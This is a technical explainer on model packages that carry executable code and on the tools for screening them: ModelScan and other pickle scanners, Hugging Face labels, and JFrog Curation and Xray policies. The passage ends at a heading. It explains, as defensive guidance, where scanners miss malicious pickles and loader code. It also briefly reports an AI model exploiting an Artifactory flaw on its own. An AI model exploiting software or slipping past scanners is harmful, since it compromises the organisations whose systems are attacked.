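# Enterprise Registry Policies and Static Scanners for Model Packages That Contain Code

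## What a model package contains and where an organisation can check it

A trained machine-learning model consists mostly of numbers, called weights, that are adjusted during training to suit the model's task. Using the model elsewhere also requires a description of how the weights combine, routines that turn a sentence or an image into numerical input, and suitable versions of certain software libraries. Developers therefore distribute the weights and these other components together in a model package, which is an archive, directory or repository that often includes executable code. A company that loads a package containing such code runs it with whatever access the loading process has. Scanners examine the files for signs of danger. Artifact repositories and model registries (systems that store named, versioned models and control who may register, approve and use them) apply the company's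 rules about which packages its staff can obtain and deploy.

### Why models travel with code

Early neural networks consisted of standard layers, so a configuration file could describe one completely. Current language models often include non-standard parts. Siddiq, Romel and colleagues (2026) explain in *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting Ecosystems* that a team that invents a new way to encode word positions has to publish the Python code for it along with the weights, because otherwise every user would have to write that code again. The repository of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, for instance, includes a Python configuration script. Such files are loader code, which is Python source in a model package that builds the model or prepares its inputs and outputs.

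Siddiq and colleagues measured how common custom code is on public model hubs, the websites where developers share models. They searched for repositories with a custom-code tag or with Python files whose names the loading libraries look for. On Hugging Face, the largest hub in the study, 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories (1.74%) qualified. The share was 3.20% on OpenCSG and 4.65% on ModelScope, while all 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub relied on custom code. The percentages are low partly because the search did not count repositories that store a model in a serialized form that runs code on loading, with no Python file beside it. The number of custom-code repositories added to Hugging Face each month rose from fewer than a hundred in late 2022 to 4,898 in April 2025.

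Companies have more ordinary reasons for including code in a model package. MLflow is an open-source toolkit for tracking and packaging models. *Package your model for Model Serving*, a guide from the data-platform company Databricks, recommends MLflow's custom Python format when inputs need preprocessing, when an application needs the raw outputs in another form, when the model's logic branches depending on the request, or when MLflow doesn't natively support the framework.

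Some models are more than arrays. A pipeline from scikit-learn, a library for traditional machine learning, is a Python object that chains several steps, each with its own class and learned settings. Developers often save such objects with pickle, Python's object serialization format, whose files can call functions while Python reads them. According to the documentation for Python's *pickle* module, a pickle normally stores a class or function by name, without its code, so the module that defines it must be importable wherever someone opens the file. A company that writes its own preprocessing class must therefore ship the source with the pickle or put the class in a library that the receiving machine installs.

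### Sorting formats by what they can execute

Researchers commonly divide model formats into two types. *DITTO* (2026), a paper on a scanner for pickle-based models, distinguishes data-based formats, which hold only what a fixed schema permits, from code-based formats, which carry instructions for rebuilding objects. Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2025) make the same distinction in *On the (In)Security of Loading Machine Learning Models* and also consider whether the file alone is enough to restore the model. If it is not, code from elsewhere must supply the missing part. A finer classification based on what can run is more useful to an organisation writing a policy.

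Tensor-only formats store numerical arrays and metadata but no executable instructions. The best-known example is safetensors, which Hugging Face's *Safetensors is Joining the PyTorch Foundation* (2026) describes as a JSON header of at most 100 MB followed by raw tensor data. Loading software reads the header and maps the arrays into memory without running anything in the file. Safetensors is now the default format on the Hugging Face hub. But the file does not define the model's architecture, so the program that opens it needs that definition from an installed library or from loader code, which means a package with safetensors weights can still run its author's Python.

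Every other format is, to some degree, code-bearing, meaning it can carry instructions that run when someone loads or uses the model. The mildest case is a computation graph with a fixed set of operators, such as a file in ONNX, a format for moving models between frameworks. A runtime executes the operators listed in the graph, so the model can do only what those operators do. ONNX defines two standard families of operators, but its library also supports custom ones, which need extra software to run. The protection a fixed set gives depends on which operators it contains. SavedModel, TensorFlow's format, is also a graph, and TensorFlow's security policy warns that the available operations are powerful enough that users should treat loading an untrusted graph as running arbitrary code.

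A pickle is a serialized Python object, stored as a sequence of instructions that Python follows to rebuild the object as it reads the file. An instruction can import a module and call a function from it, so code can run before the user runs the model. *PickleBall* (2025), a paper on loading such files more safely, describes the format as permitting nearly arbitrary operations. *DITTO* points out that frameworks wrap pickles in ZIP, TAR or compressed containers. This makes pickles easy to overlook, because a scanner has to open the container first.

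Other packages include Python source. A common example is a Hugging Face repository with a custom architecture. When a user loads the model with `trust_remote_code=True`, the library downloads the author's Python files, imports them and runs them with the user's privileges. TorchScript, a PyTorch export format, also belongs in this group. *TorchScript Model Arbitrary Code Execution Suspected at Model Load Time*, an entry in Palo Alto Networks' threat database, describes the format as a directory of Python source files and pickles and advises users to treat it as an executable code package.

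Several popular formats don't fit neatly into one of these groups. A `.keras` file, from the Keras library, is a ZIP archive built around a JSON description, but it can include "Lambda" layers that embed Python bytecode. Keras has a safe mode, on by default, that blocks these layers. Digregorio and colleagues nevertheless found six previously unknown vulnerabilities in loading mechanisms that their makers promote as secure, including Keras's safe mode, and each allowed arbitrary code execution. They conclude that no file format can guarantee safe loading. A model labelled "pickle-free" can also run code. For custom Python models, MLflow's *Pickle-Free Model format* recommends an option called Models From Code, which replaces the pickle with a Python script. The script is easier to read than a pickle, but loading the model runs it, so an organisation that bans pickle and accepts this substitute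 still has executable code in its model packages.

### An example package

Suppose that a bank wants to sort customer complaints by subject, and that one of its data scientists finds a suitable model on a public hub. The model comes in MLflow's layout:

```
complaint-classifier/
├── MLmodel
├── python_model.pkl
├── code/
│   └── text_cleaning.py
└── requirements.txt
```

This arrangement is ordinary. The sample package in the Chan Zuckerberg Initiative's *Why Use MLflow to Package Models*, which contains a biology model called TranscriptFormer, has the same four elements, plus a folder of weights and vocabularies and more files that describe the software environment.

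`MLmodel` is a short text file of metadata. It can record the MLflow version, the expected form of inputs and outputs, and the model's "flavors", MLflow's term for the ways other tools can load it. Its `loader_module` field names the Python module that MLflow imports to load the model. A reviewer might miss this if they take the whole file for bookkeeping.

`python_model.pkl` is the classifier, a pickled Python object. `text_cleaning.py` is loader code that strips signatures and account numbers from a complaint before classification. `requirements.txt` is a dependency manifest, a file that lists the software a model package needs. A line such as `scikit-learn==1.3.2` pins a library to one version. By default, MLflow records the libraries it infers the model needs directly. It adds their dependencies only if the author turns on locking or works from an existing lockfile.

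When the bank deploys the package, a serving platform first reads `requirements.txt` and installs the libraries it lists. (Calling MLflow's `load_model` function in a notebook skips this step and relies on the libraries already being installed.) MLflow then reads `MLmodel`, adds the `code` folder to the places where Python looks for modules, and imports the loader module. The loader opens `python_model.pkl`, whose instructions import the classes and functions they refer to, including any in `text_cleaning.py`. If the author has written a `load_context` routine, it runs once at this stage. The `predict` routine runs on every complaint that the bank submits. Code that the author wrote or chose therefore runs at several separate times, some of them long after anyone has looked at the package.

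### Where a check can happen, and what can follow

The first check can happen at upload. Hugging Face runs an antivirus program on every file that an author uploads, lists the suspicious modules that a pickle would import, and also uses outside scanning services. The bank has no say in how thorough these checks are. It can first run its own checks at download, if it routes traffic through a repository proxy, an internal server that downloads, caches and filters packages from public sources. These checks cover only employees who download through the proxy.

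The data scientist next registers the classifier, which gives it a name and a version number in the bank's model registry. Later, somebody promotes that version to production, marking it as fit to handle real complaints. At deployment, the serving platform builds a software environment from the manifest. Finally, a process loads the files, though the loading software can block them. MLflow, for example, has a setting that rejects models that would run their own code.

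An early check protects more machines but has less information to work with. When the author uploads the classifier, nobody can know which versions of the unlisted libraries the bank will install three months later. A check at deployment can inspect the installed versions. A check at loading covers a package however it arrived, including by email from a colleague, provided that every machine has the check switched on.

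Databricks' *Log, load, and register MLflow models* describes a workflow in which users first log a model, which saves it in MLflow's records, and then register it. Logging can execute code. MLflow runs a Models From Code script during logging to confirm that the script is valid, and it loads a model during saving when it has to infer the model's requirements. If the data scientist logs the classifier again before registering it, a scan at registration protects the colleagues who use it afterwards, but the data scientist's own machine may already have run any code inside it.

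A scanner or policy checks a model version and assigns it a verdict, such as clean, suspicious or malicious. The organisation then decides how to respond. It can label the model, which shows the verdict beside it and leaves the choice to the user. Hugging Face does this with findings from the software company JFrog, according to its *Third-party scanner* page. An organisation can also alert its security team while the model stays available. It can quarantine the version, so that users cannot load it until someone reviews or releases it, or block it outright. The response can also depend on the verdict. Palo Alto Networks keeps separate entries for TorchScript models with conclusively malicious code and for those that only contain a suspicious operator, so a customer could block the first kind and quarantine the second.

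A false positive, a harmless model that a scanner flags as dangerous, does more harm when the response is stricter. With a label, the bank's data scientist loses a few minutes reading the report, whereas a block may leave the project without its model. Hugging Face observes that code inside model weights is not always malicious, so false positives do occur. A false negative, a dangerous model that passes as harmless, triggers no response.

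### Static inspection and observed execution

Static inspection means examining a file's contents without running it. For `python_model.pkl`, a scanner can list the instructions in the pickle and the functions they would call. For `text_cleaning.py`, it can analyse the source as a compiler would, or search the text. The tools that Siddiq and colleagues applied to loader code use different methods. Bandit searches a program's syntax tree for risky calls, CodeQL traces how data moves between parts of a program, Semgrep matches patterns in the code, and YARA searches for strings and byte sequences characteristic of malware.

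The alternative is to run the file in a sandbox, an isolated environment without access to real data or credentials. An analyst or automated service loads the package there and records which files the process opens, which programs it starts and which network addresses it contacts.

Static inspection reads a package's code without exposing a machine to it, and can cover branches that a test run would never reach. It has much more trouble with anything determined only during execution, such as a function name that the program assembles or a second file that it downloads. Running the package under observation shows what the code did, but only under the conditions of that run. Palo Alto Networks distinguishes threats that fire when a model loads from those that fire at inference, when the model handles a request. A sandbox that loaded the complaint classifier but never submitted a complaint would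 not reveal what `predict` does.

### The main views

Some practitioners would scan packages with tools such as ModelScan, flag dangerous content and otherwise let people use the models they need. Others would enforce rules at the repository, where a product such as JFrog Artifactory can block a model that breaks a rule before any developer receives it. A third group would require permissions and approval through a registry such as Databricks Unity Catalog, relying on knowing who registered a model and who is allowed to run it. The strictest would distrust the author's code whatever a scan finds, and either refuse to load it or run it only in a sandbox. TensorFlow recommends a sandbox for untrusted models on the grounds that there are currently no good ways to detect malicious ones.

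## Scanning files for dangerous instructions: ModelScan and similar tools

An organisation can start scanning model packages without requiring publishers to re-release their models in a safer format or data scientists to switch frameworks. This matters because pickle is still common. According to *DITTO*, 929 of 10,023 popular Hugging Face repositories created between July 2025 and June 2026 (9.3%) contained pickle-based models, including some from OpenAI, NVIDIA and IBM.

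Static scanners inspect a package without running its code, and they can check far more packages than human reviewers could. By April 2025, the security company Protect AI had scanned 4.47 million model versions on Hugging Face and reported 352,000 unsafe or suspicious issues in 51,700 models, according to figures cited by Digregorio and colleagues.

Scanners work best against crude attacks. To start a program on the victim's machine, a pickle must call a function that can do so, and in the usual attack the file contains that function's name. In *Open-Sourcing ModelAudit*, Chhabria recalls that JFrog found roughly 100 such models on Hugging Face. Chhabria, whose employer Promptfoo makes a competing scanner, calls these the obvious cases, but they can still harm a company that doesn't check its model files.

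Model scanners are slower than vendors suggest, but still fast enough to run more than once. The documentation for *ModelScan*, a free command-line scanner from Protect AI, promises results in seconds for most models. *Beyond F1* (Lan, Pandurangan and colleagues, 2026) timed three scanners on 170 small test files at eBay. ModelScan took a median of 14.3 seconds per file, against 0.96 seconds for Promptfoo's ModelAudit and 0.06 seconds for Fickling, a pickle analyser from the security firm Trail of Bits. The study did not record the hardware, so the times are useful mainly for comparing the tools. Even 14 seconds is short next to the time it takes to download a large model, so an organisation can reasonably repeat the check. Protect AI recommends scanning a pre-trained model before anyone loads it, after any further training, and again before deployment, in case somebody has altered the stored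 copy.

### How ModelScan works through a package

ModelScan accepts a file or a folder. It lists every file in a folder and its subfolders. If a file is a ZIP archive, as most PyTorch models are, ModelScan also opens it and treats each member as a separate file. It opens only one level of archives, and a ZIP within a ZIP produces an error.

The scanner then identifies each file's format. ModelScan uses the extension: `.pkl` and `.joblib` mean pickle, `.pt` and `.pth` mean PyTorch, `.h5` and `.keras` mean Keras, `.pb` means TensorFlow, and `.npy` means a NumPy array. Protect AI lists automatic format detection among the features of Guardian, its paid product.

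ModelScan then passes the file to its format-specific scanners. A scanner that handles the format returns any issues and errors. If none of them handles it, ModelScan adds the file to a list of skipped files. The final report therefore draws on lists of issues, errors and skipped files. A file may have no listed issues because it is harmless, because the scan failed, or because no scanner opened it.

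The formats ModelScan can scan depend on which components are installed. The basic package handles pickles, but TensorFlow and HDF5 files (the older Keras format) need optional components that the user must name during installation. Products that include ModelScan may support fewer formats. For example, the ModelScan step in the pipeline tool Harness does not support TensorFlow's format or the newer Keras one, although ModelScan itself reads both.

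### What it looks for in each format

Protect AI's documentation describes ModelScan as reading a file byte by byte, like a string, and looking for unsafe code signatures. For pickles, however, the scanner decodes the file into its sequence of instructions and picks out those that import something. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* explains the same technique. Python has a standard module for this, which lists a pickle's instructions without executing them.

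Most imports in a pickle use one of two instructions. `GLOBAL` contains the names of the module and function. `STACK_GLOBAL` takes those names from the stack, a working area where earlier instructions have put them, so the scanner has to look back through the file to find them. A separate instruction, `REDUCE`, calls an imported function with arguments the pickle supplies. ModelScan bases its findings on imports, so if a pickle imports a function that runs system commands, ModelScan reports it even if the pickle never calls the function.

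The scanner then checks each imported name against a denylist, a list of forbidden items, and allows everything else. Some entries cover a whole module, such as `os`, Python's interface to the operating system. Others cover single functions, such as `eval`, which executes a string as code. The scanner does not analyze what the pickle as a whole would do.

For Keras models, ModelScan searches the stored description of the network for Lambda layers. It reports any it finds but does not assess the Python code inside, so the user has to find out what the code does from the model's author or with another tool. *Models Are Codes* (2024), a study of malicious models on public hubs, describes a more thorough method that decompiles the layer's bytecode so that an analyst can see what it does.

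A TensorFlow SavedModel stores its computation graph in `saved_model.pb`, and the graph lists each operator the model uses. ModelScan looks for two in particular, `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`. JFrog's *TensorFlow SavedModel with malicious operators* explains that these can leak data or overwrite files when someone loads the model. In Protect AI's example, an attacker uses a model with both operators to read a user's cloud credentials and write them somewhere else. ModelScan would report `ReadFile` in the same way if a harmless model used it to read images from disk.

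ModelScan ranks its findings by what the forbidden item could do:

- **CRITICAL** covers imports that can execute code or reach the operating system, such as `eval`, `exec`, `os` and `subprocess`.
- **HIGH** covers items that do not run arbitrary code themselves but that an attacker could still exploit. Modules that make web requests are in this group, as are `ReadFile` and `WriteFile`.
- **MEDIUM** applies to Keras Lambda layers.
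- **LOW** exists on the scale, but the default settings assign nothing to it.

ModelScan gives each unsafe operator on its list a fixed severity, so a Lambda layer that doubles its input and one that deletes files both rate MEDIUM. DefectDojo's *ModelScan*, a guide to importing the scanner's reports into a tool for tracking security findings, notes that the findings have no CVE number, the standard identifier for a published vulnerability. A finding means that the model contains an unsafe operator, not that the model has a known flaw or that its author meant harm. Protect AI therefore tells users to contact the model's author about any finding and acknowledges that some embedded code is there for convenience.

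### Scanning the complaint classifier

The bank's security team could scan the package from the previous section with this command:

```
modelscan -p complaint-classifier/ --show-skipped
```

ModelScan examines `python_model.pkl` and skips the other three files, because `MLmodel` has no extension that ModelScan recognises and the tool has no scanner for Python source or plain text. The `--show-skipped` option prints the names of the skipped files.

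Suppose the pickle imports a few scikit-learn classes and one function from `text_cleaning`. None of these is on the denylist, so the scan finds no issues. ModelScan does not follow the import and open `text_cleaning.py`, so it would still find no issues if that file sent every complaint to an outside server. This kind of scan also does not examine the libraries that `requirements.txt` would install.

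When ModelScan finishes, it returns an exit code, a number that indicates how the run ended. Automated pipelines often act on this number alone.

| Exit code | Documented meaning | What a pipeline can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The scan finished and found no vulnerabilities | The files that ModelScan examined contained nothing on its denylist |
| 1 | The scan finished and found vulnerabilities | There is at least one finding, of any severity |
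| 2 | ModelScan hit an error while scanning | There is no complete verdict |
| 3 | The user supplied no supported files | There is no verdict |
| 4 | The command had invalid or incomplete options | The scan did not run as intended |

ModelScan returns exit code 0 for the complaint classifier, although it did not read three of the package's four files. The code covers the whole run, and ModelScan returns 3 only if it could not examine any files, so one clean pickle is enough to produce a 0. A pipeline that accepts every 0 would record the package as clean. If the bank received the same package as a TAR archive, which ModelScan does not open, the code would be 3.

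A pipeline can also treat exit codes 0 and 3 as the same result. Securegit 0.8.5, an open-source replacement for the version-control program git, includes code to run ModelScan. When ModelScan returns 3, securegit produces an empty list of findings, as it does for a clean model. Exit code 4 can also produce an empty list, because securegit has no rule for that code and returns an empty list whenever it cannot parse ModelScan's output. Securegit requests JSON output with `--json`, but ModelScan's documentation lists only `-r json` for this. If ModelScan rejects the command, securegit could therefore report the model as clean.

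Lan and colleagues grouped their test files into 145 families, each built around one specimen. ModelScan 0.8.6 gave no definitive judgement on 78 of them, 48 of which were malicious. Every judgement it did give was correct, so a user who looked only at its accuracy would not have noticed the missing ones. The test files were synthetic and mostly pickle and PyTorch, so the proportion may be quite different for the models a company downloads.

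A safer pipeline would hold the model on exit codes 2, 3 and 4, and would accept a 0 only after confirming that another check covers any skipped files. It would also need to read the full report after a 1, because the exit code does not distinguish a Lambda layer from an operating system command. Palo Alto Networks, which has acquired Protect AI, makes some of this easier in its commercial scanner. The scanner's results include separate counts of scanned and skipped files and a plain-language explanation when a scan fails, according to the company's *Viewing Scan Results*.

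### Picklescan, Fickling and ModelAudit

Protect AI credits picklescan, an older and narrower tool by Matthieu Maitre, as the inspiration for ModelScan. Picklescan checks imports against a safe list and a dangerous list, and treats anything on neither list as suspicious. *DITTO* classes it as a hybrid because it uses both lists. In strict mode, picklescan uses only the safe list and reports every import that isn't on it.

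Fickling translates a pickle into readable Python, which helps an analyst understand what a flagged file does. It has also gained a scanner based on an allowlist.

ModelAudit covers far more formats. Chhabria counts more than 42, against about eight for ModelScan, four for picklescan and two for Fickling. This selection from Chhabria's comparison shows the position in March 2026:

| Format | picklescan | Fickling | ModelScan | ModelAudit |
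|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pickle | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Keras (`.h5`, `.keras`) | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Skops (scikit-learn) | No | No | No | Yes |
| ONNX | No | No | No | Yes |
| Safetensors | No | No | No | Yes |
| TAR archives | No | No | No | Yes |
| JSON and YAML configuration | No | No | No | Yes |

The depth of inspection varies by format. According to Promptfoo's *ModelAudit Scanners*, the ONNX scanner looks for custom operators and for references to files outside the model. For safetensors, the tool checks that the header is well formed and checks the metadata for suspicious content. It also examines chat templates, which are small text programs that format a conversation for a language model. A vulnerable version of the llama-cpp-python library could execute code from a chat template.

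A file type marked "yes" in a coverage table can also receive only minimal checks. ModelAudit, for instance, would open the bank's `requirements.txt` because it has a scanner for `.txt` files. That scanner's documented checks are for unusually large files and unexpected content types, and neither would reveal a dangerous library in the list.

Wider coverage brings more false alarms. Chhabria reports none in a final test on 100 real models, but ModelAudit flagged most of the harmless specimens in Lan and colleagues' benchmark. The disagreement is partly about what a warning means. A ModelAudit warning means that a file can run code when loaded, but Lan and colleagues counted the warning as wrong if the code was benign.

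### How Hugging Face combines scanners

Hugging Face uses several scanners because each detects different things. Its antivirus program is ClamAV, and Hugging Face's *Malware Scanning* explains that every saved change to a repository triggers a scan. Picklescan lists a pickle's imports, and the site shows that list beside the file. Hugging Face also uses outside services, including Protect AI's Guardian and JFrog's scanner.

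Cisco, whose researchers maintain ClamAV, announced in a partnership with Hugging Face that an updated version detects pickle exploits in `.pkl` and `.pt` files. Chhabria's examples from 2026 support this, since ClamAV flagged several pickles in them by matching known signatures. Hugging Face's *Pickle Scanning* page states that ClamAV does not cover pickle exploits, but the page predates the announcement and is probably out of date, since it still calls safetensors an experiment.

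The site combines the scanners' results into one label by taking the most severe. Digregorio and colleagues tested this by uploading models that exploited flaws they had found in Keras and in Skops, a format for scikit-learn models. One of the Keras models got past JFrog's scanner but not Protect AI's, and the site correctly labeled it "Unsafe". Under the same rule, a false positive from one scanner is enough to flag a harmless model.

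The site's final label is unreliable if no scanner supports the format. Two of the Skops files were labelled "Safe", although none of the scanners could analyse them. Protect AI's scanner had returned "No issue" and JFrog's "not a model", and the site treated both results as signs of safety. A pipeline that confuses codes 0 and 3 makes the same mistake, but here the public sees the result. Such labels may well affect users' behaviour. Digregorio and colleagues surveyed 53 practitioners, and 39 said they would feel more comfortable loading a shared model from a hub with built-in scanners.

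A missing badge is also ambiguous. Hugging Face says the file may be waiting for its scan, may be in the middle of it, or may have caused an error.

An "Unsafe" label warns users but does not prevent them from downloading the model. According to Hugging Face's documentation, users see a warning message and the owner should remove the file; the documentation mentions no block. Trail of Bits' *Fickling's new AI/ML pickle file scanner* (2025) describes the warning as a small tag beside the file. People evidently continue to use labelled repositories. *DITTO* lists 21 files marked "unsafe" in its sample, and the most popular repository containing one had about 600,000 downloads a month. A further 2,998 files, about a third of those with a scan result, carried the intermediate label "caution", which is so common that users may stop reading it.

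A company can base its own rule on the label. *Securing LLM dependencies against serialisation attacks*, from Cloudsmith, which sells a repository service, gives a policy that refuses any model Hugging Face has not marked as safe. This policy would stop the 21 unsafe files, but it would have admitted the two Skops files.

### The objection to denylists

A denylist covers only the functions its maintainers thought to include. An attacker needs only one unlisted function that has the desired effect, and can look for it in Python's large standard library and the many other packages usually installed on the machine that loads the model. *PickleBall* demonstrated this weakness in 2025 with harmful pickles that ModelScan passed as benign. In *DITTO*'s tests, ModelScan missed every malicious file of a type that reaches a dangerous function without importing it by name.

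The number of published security advisories suggests that such gaps are routine. Chhabria counts more than 60 for picklescan and 12 for Fickling. CyberScoop's *Hugging Face platform continues to be plagued by vulnerable pickles* quotes Karlo Zanki, a researcher at the security firm ReversingLabs, who criticised such lists as "not scalable or adaptable" after the firm found two malicious models that picklescan had not flagged.

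The maintainers acknowledge that their scanners have limits. Hugging Face states that its pickle scan is "not 100% foolproof", that it maintains the lists on a best-effort basis, and that users remain responsible for deciding what is safe. Protect AI invites people to report attacks that ModelScan does not yet cover. Chhabria says the maintainers of Fickling and picklescan quickly fixed the gaps that Promptfoo reported, and expects every pickle scanner to have some gaps.

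This reply is a good defence of scanning as one precaution among several. Each correction makes a known attack harder to repeat, and an attacker who has to search for an unlisted function has more work than one who copies an old example. But a correction helps only the organisations that update the scanner and then rescan their stored models. The reply also does not justify a pipeline that loads every model whose scan reports no problems.

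Allowlists avoid the central problem by reporting anything unfamiliar, but whoever writes the list can allow too much. Fickling treated all of Python's standard library as likely to be safe, including modules that open network connections, until Promptfoo reported the error and Trail of Bits corrected it. A list that is too strict rejects ordinary models. Chhabria writes that the pickle instructions for the same scikit-learn model depend on how its author saved it and can change with a newer version of Python, so a list that works today may flag clean models after an upgrade.

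The complaint classifier would fail a strict allowlist because it imports from `text_cleaning`, a module that no scanner's maintainers have seen. Someone at the bank would then have to read the file. ModelScan's denylist lets the same import through without a warning.

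## Blocking models at the artifact repository: Artifactory and policy rules

Warning labels leave the decision to each user, and nobody reads them when an automated build fetches a model. If every download in the company passes through a repository proxy, the security team can set one rule for everyone, and the proxy blocks any model that breaks it.

JFrog sells three products that work together. Artifactory stores packages and fetches them from public sources, Xray analyses them, and Curation controls whether Artifactory delivers a requested package.

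Most of the evidence for this approach comes from JFrog. According to JFrog (2026), Curation blocks 99% of malicious packages before they reach developers. That figure appears to combine the 78% of threats that JFrog identified before anyone started a download with the 95% of the rest that it identified within 48 hours, for a total of 98.9%. A developer who requested one of the latter packages before JFrog identified it could still have received it, unless the developer's company held back new releases, which JFrog recommends doing for 14 days. The figures cover open-source components in general, so the rate for models alone may be quite different.

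JFrog also quotes the security chief of a Fortune 100 company, who counted about 1,800 infected applications after an attack through npm, the JavaScript package registry. By the next attack the company had switched on Curation, and the security chief counted no infected applications. The two attacks may not have been comparable, but the account illustrates the main attraction of a central rule, that it takes effect for everybody at once.

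Attackers can exploit the repository software itself. SC Media's *JFrog Artifactory flaw exploited days after patch release* reports that an AI model exploited a flaw in Artifactory on its own in July 2026.

### How a request passes through Artifactory

Suppose the complaint classifier is on Hugging Face and the bank uses Artifactory. An administrator first creates a remote repository, Artifactory's name for a repository proxy. JFrog's *Hugging Face Repositories* gives huggingface.co as the only outside address that Artifactory supports for Hugging Face models. The data scientist then sets the environment variable `HF_ENDPOINT` so that Hugging Face's software sends its requests to Artifactory. A machine without this setting contacts Hugging Face directly and bypasses the rules, so the bank also needs to block direct access on its network.

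The first request for the classifier goes through these steps:

1. The data scientist calls `snapshot_download`, a Hugging Face function that fetches all of a model's files, and the request reaches Artifactory.
2. Curation looks the model up in the JFrog Catalog, a database of findings that JFrog has already compiled. It does not download and scan the model at this point, as JFrog's *Stop Risky Components Entering Your Software Supply Chain* explains.
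3. Curation compares the Catalog's record with each policy that applies to the request.
4. If no policy blocks the model, Artifactory fetches the files from Hugging Face, stores a copy in its cache and delivers them. If any policy blocks it, the data scientist receives a 403 error, the standard web code for a refusal.

JFrog's *Features and Capabilities* gives an average lookup time of about 100 milliseconds per request. The lookup is fast because JFrog has already scanned the models. Hugging Face automatically notifies JFrog when models change, and JFrog adds its findings to Xray's database, according to JFrog's *Malicious Package Detection*.

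JFrog says the Catalog covers 97.1% of Hugging Face models. The missing 2.9% would be about 60,000 of the 2.1 million repositories that Siddiq and colleagues counted. Each policy has a setting that either blocks packages not yet in the Catalog or skips them, leaving the decision to the other policies. JFrog expects to analyse such a package within four hours, so blocking usually causes a short delay. Skipping lets the newest models through before JFrog has examined them.

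The way a company arranges its repositories can also let blocked packages through. Artifactory lets administrators combine several repositories behind one address, as a virtual repository. JFrog warns that when Curation blocks a package in one of them, Artifactory searches the others, so a second remote repository without Curation could deliver the same package. JFrog recommends a single remote repository for each outside source, with Curation switched on for all of them. If no other repository has the package, the user receives a 404 "not found" error and may not realise that a policy blocked it.

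Older Hugging Face repositories in Artifactory also have to move to JFrog's new "Machine Learning" storage layout to keep all their functions. JFrog set June 2026 as the date for deprecating the original layout. JFrog's *Deprecations in Process* describes the migration as automated, but an administrator who later restores the old layout loses any packages added since the migration.

### How Xray decides that a model is malicious

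JFrog's *Detecting Malicious AI Models* describes the two steps Xray uses to classify a model. Scanners first identify models that execute code while loading. A verification system then analyses that code to determine whether it is malicious. ModelScan has no equivalent of the second step, which JFrog added partly because it believed other scanners raise too many false alarms (JFrog, 2025).

As a result, an Xray finding and a Hugging Face warning mean different things. JFrog notes that Xray and Hugging Face can each flag a model that the other passes. A model with no malicious finding in Xray may still run code on loading, if JFrog's system has classified that code as harmless, so a bank cannot use this verdict to refuse every model that runs code.

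JFrog gives more detail about how it judges ordinary software packages. Its scanners give each new package a maliciousness score. If the score is extremely high, Xray lists the package as malicious within two to four hours. If it is somewhat high, a researcher inspects the package, and a malicious verdict appears one to three days after the first scan. Until then, a policy that blocks only known malicious packages would presumably let the package through.

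For models, JFrog documents nine file types that Xray checks for malicious code:

| Type | File extensions |
|---|---|
| H5 (older Keras models) | `.h5`, `.hdf5` |
| Paddle | `.pdparams` |
| PyTorch | `.bin`, `.pt`, `.pth`, `.ckpt` |
| Pickle | `.pkl`, `.dat` |
| NumPy | `.npy` |
| Joblib | `.joblib` |
| Dill | `.dill` |
| TensorFlow SavedModel | `.pb` |
| GGUF | `.gguf` |

Xray identifies these types by the first bytes of the file as well as the extension, so renaming a file is less likely to hide it than it would be with ModelScan. JFrog's *ML Models* gives a longer list of 24 extensions, including safetensors, ONNX and the newer `.keras` format. These are the formats Xray can recognise well enough to inventory a model, but a buyer could easily mistake them for the formats it scans for malicious code.

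Python source is on neither list. JFrog describes source code scanning as "not applicable" to machine-learning models and scans only their binary files. Xray would therefore examine `python_model.pkl` in the complaint classifier but not `text_cleaning.py`. JFrog does search packages from PyPI, the public index of Python software, for signs such as obfuscated code and theft of environment variables, but loader code inside a model package does not pass through that index.

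Models that the bank makes itself get less scrutiny because Xray checks for malicious code only in models from Hugging Face. For all others, it only identifies the format. JFrog's *Supported Technologies* confirms that the findings depend on where the model came from. If the data scientist retrains the classifier and uploads the new version to a general-purpose repository in Artifactory, Xray will record that it is a pickle but will not check it for malicious code. The bank can set Xray to block downloads of unscanned files (Janardhana JL, 2022, *XRAY*), but a completed scan of this model would still not include the malicious-code check.

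JFrog offers a partial remedy in a separate command, `jf malicious-scan`, which checks model files on the user's own computer. JFrog's *Scan Your ML Models* describes it as a beta feature that works on both in-house and downloaded models. It covers a few more formats than Xray's online check, including `.keras`, but it also does not scan Python source. JFrog's platform does not keep the results, so the bank would have to build its own step to block uploads of models that the scan flags.

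### What a Curation policy can express

An administrator who creates a Curation policy chooses where it applies, one condition, and an action. The action is either to block the download or to do a "dry run", which records violations but lets the download proceed. Checking for several conditions requires several policies, and a package is stopped if it violates any blocking policy.

According to JFrog's *Create Policies*, a policy can cover the whole organisation, certain projects, certain remote repositories, all repositories for one type of package, or certain groups of users. The bank could hold its production team to a stricter rule than a research group that works on isolated machines, even if both use the same repository. But a policy for one project doesn't cover repositories that other projects share with that project, and the policy doesn't apply if Curation fails to look up the project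 during a download. The bank should therefore apply its most important rules to the whole organisation.

The choice of conditions is more restrictive for models than it first appears. JFrog's *List of Available Conditions* includes several that work for Hugging Face models:

- JFrog's researchers have identified the package as malicious.
- The package has no licence, or has one that the company does not accept.
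- The version is too new or too old, or is the only version.
- The package carries a label that the company has put on a blocked list, or lacks a label from an allowed list.

Other conditions concern published vulnerabilities, which Xray does not report for models. Another compares a cached file's checksum, a short value calculated from its contents, with the value in the Catalog, but JFrog does not list Hugging Face among the sources this condition supports. No condition checks a model's file format or whether it includes loader code, so the bank could not write a Curation policy that refuses all pickles, or all packages with Python files, unless somebody first examined and labelled the models.

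An allowlist policy is much stricter, because Artifactory then blocks every model that nobody has approved. Companies can run such a list with JFrog's AI Catalog. The list starts empty, as JFrog's *Get Started* explains, and only administrators can add models. They approve models separately for each project. When a Curation policy blocks a model, developers see a red "Blocked" badge on its page, and the buttons for using and deploying it are disabled.

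The badge refers to the latest version of the model, according to JFrog's *Viewing Curation Policy Status for AI Catalog Models*. A team that uses an older version should check that version separately. JFrog's command-line tool can do this before anyone downloads the model, since it accepts a Hugging Face model name and a specific revision. The AI Catalog also has a "Shadow AI" page, which lists models that Xray has found in the company's repositories but no administrator has approved. Listing a model there doesn't block it, and JFrog's *Detect Shadow AI* tells administrators to block models with a security policy.

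### Files already in the cache, and the record of decisions

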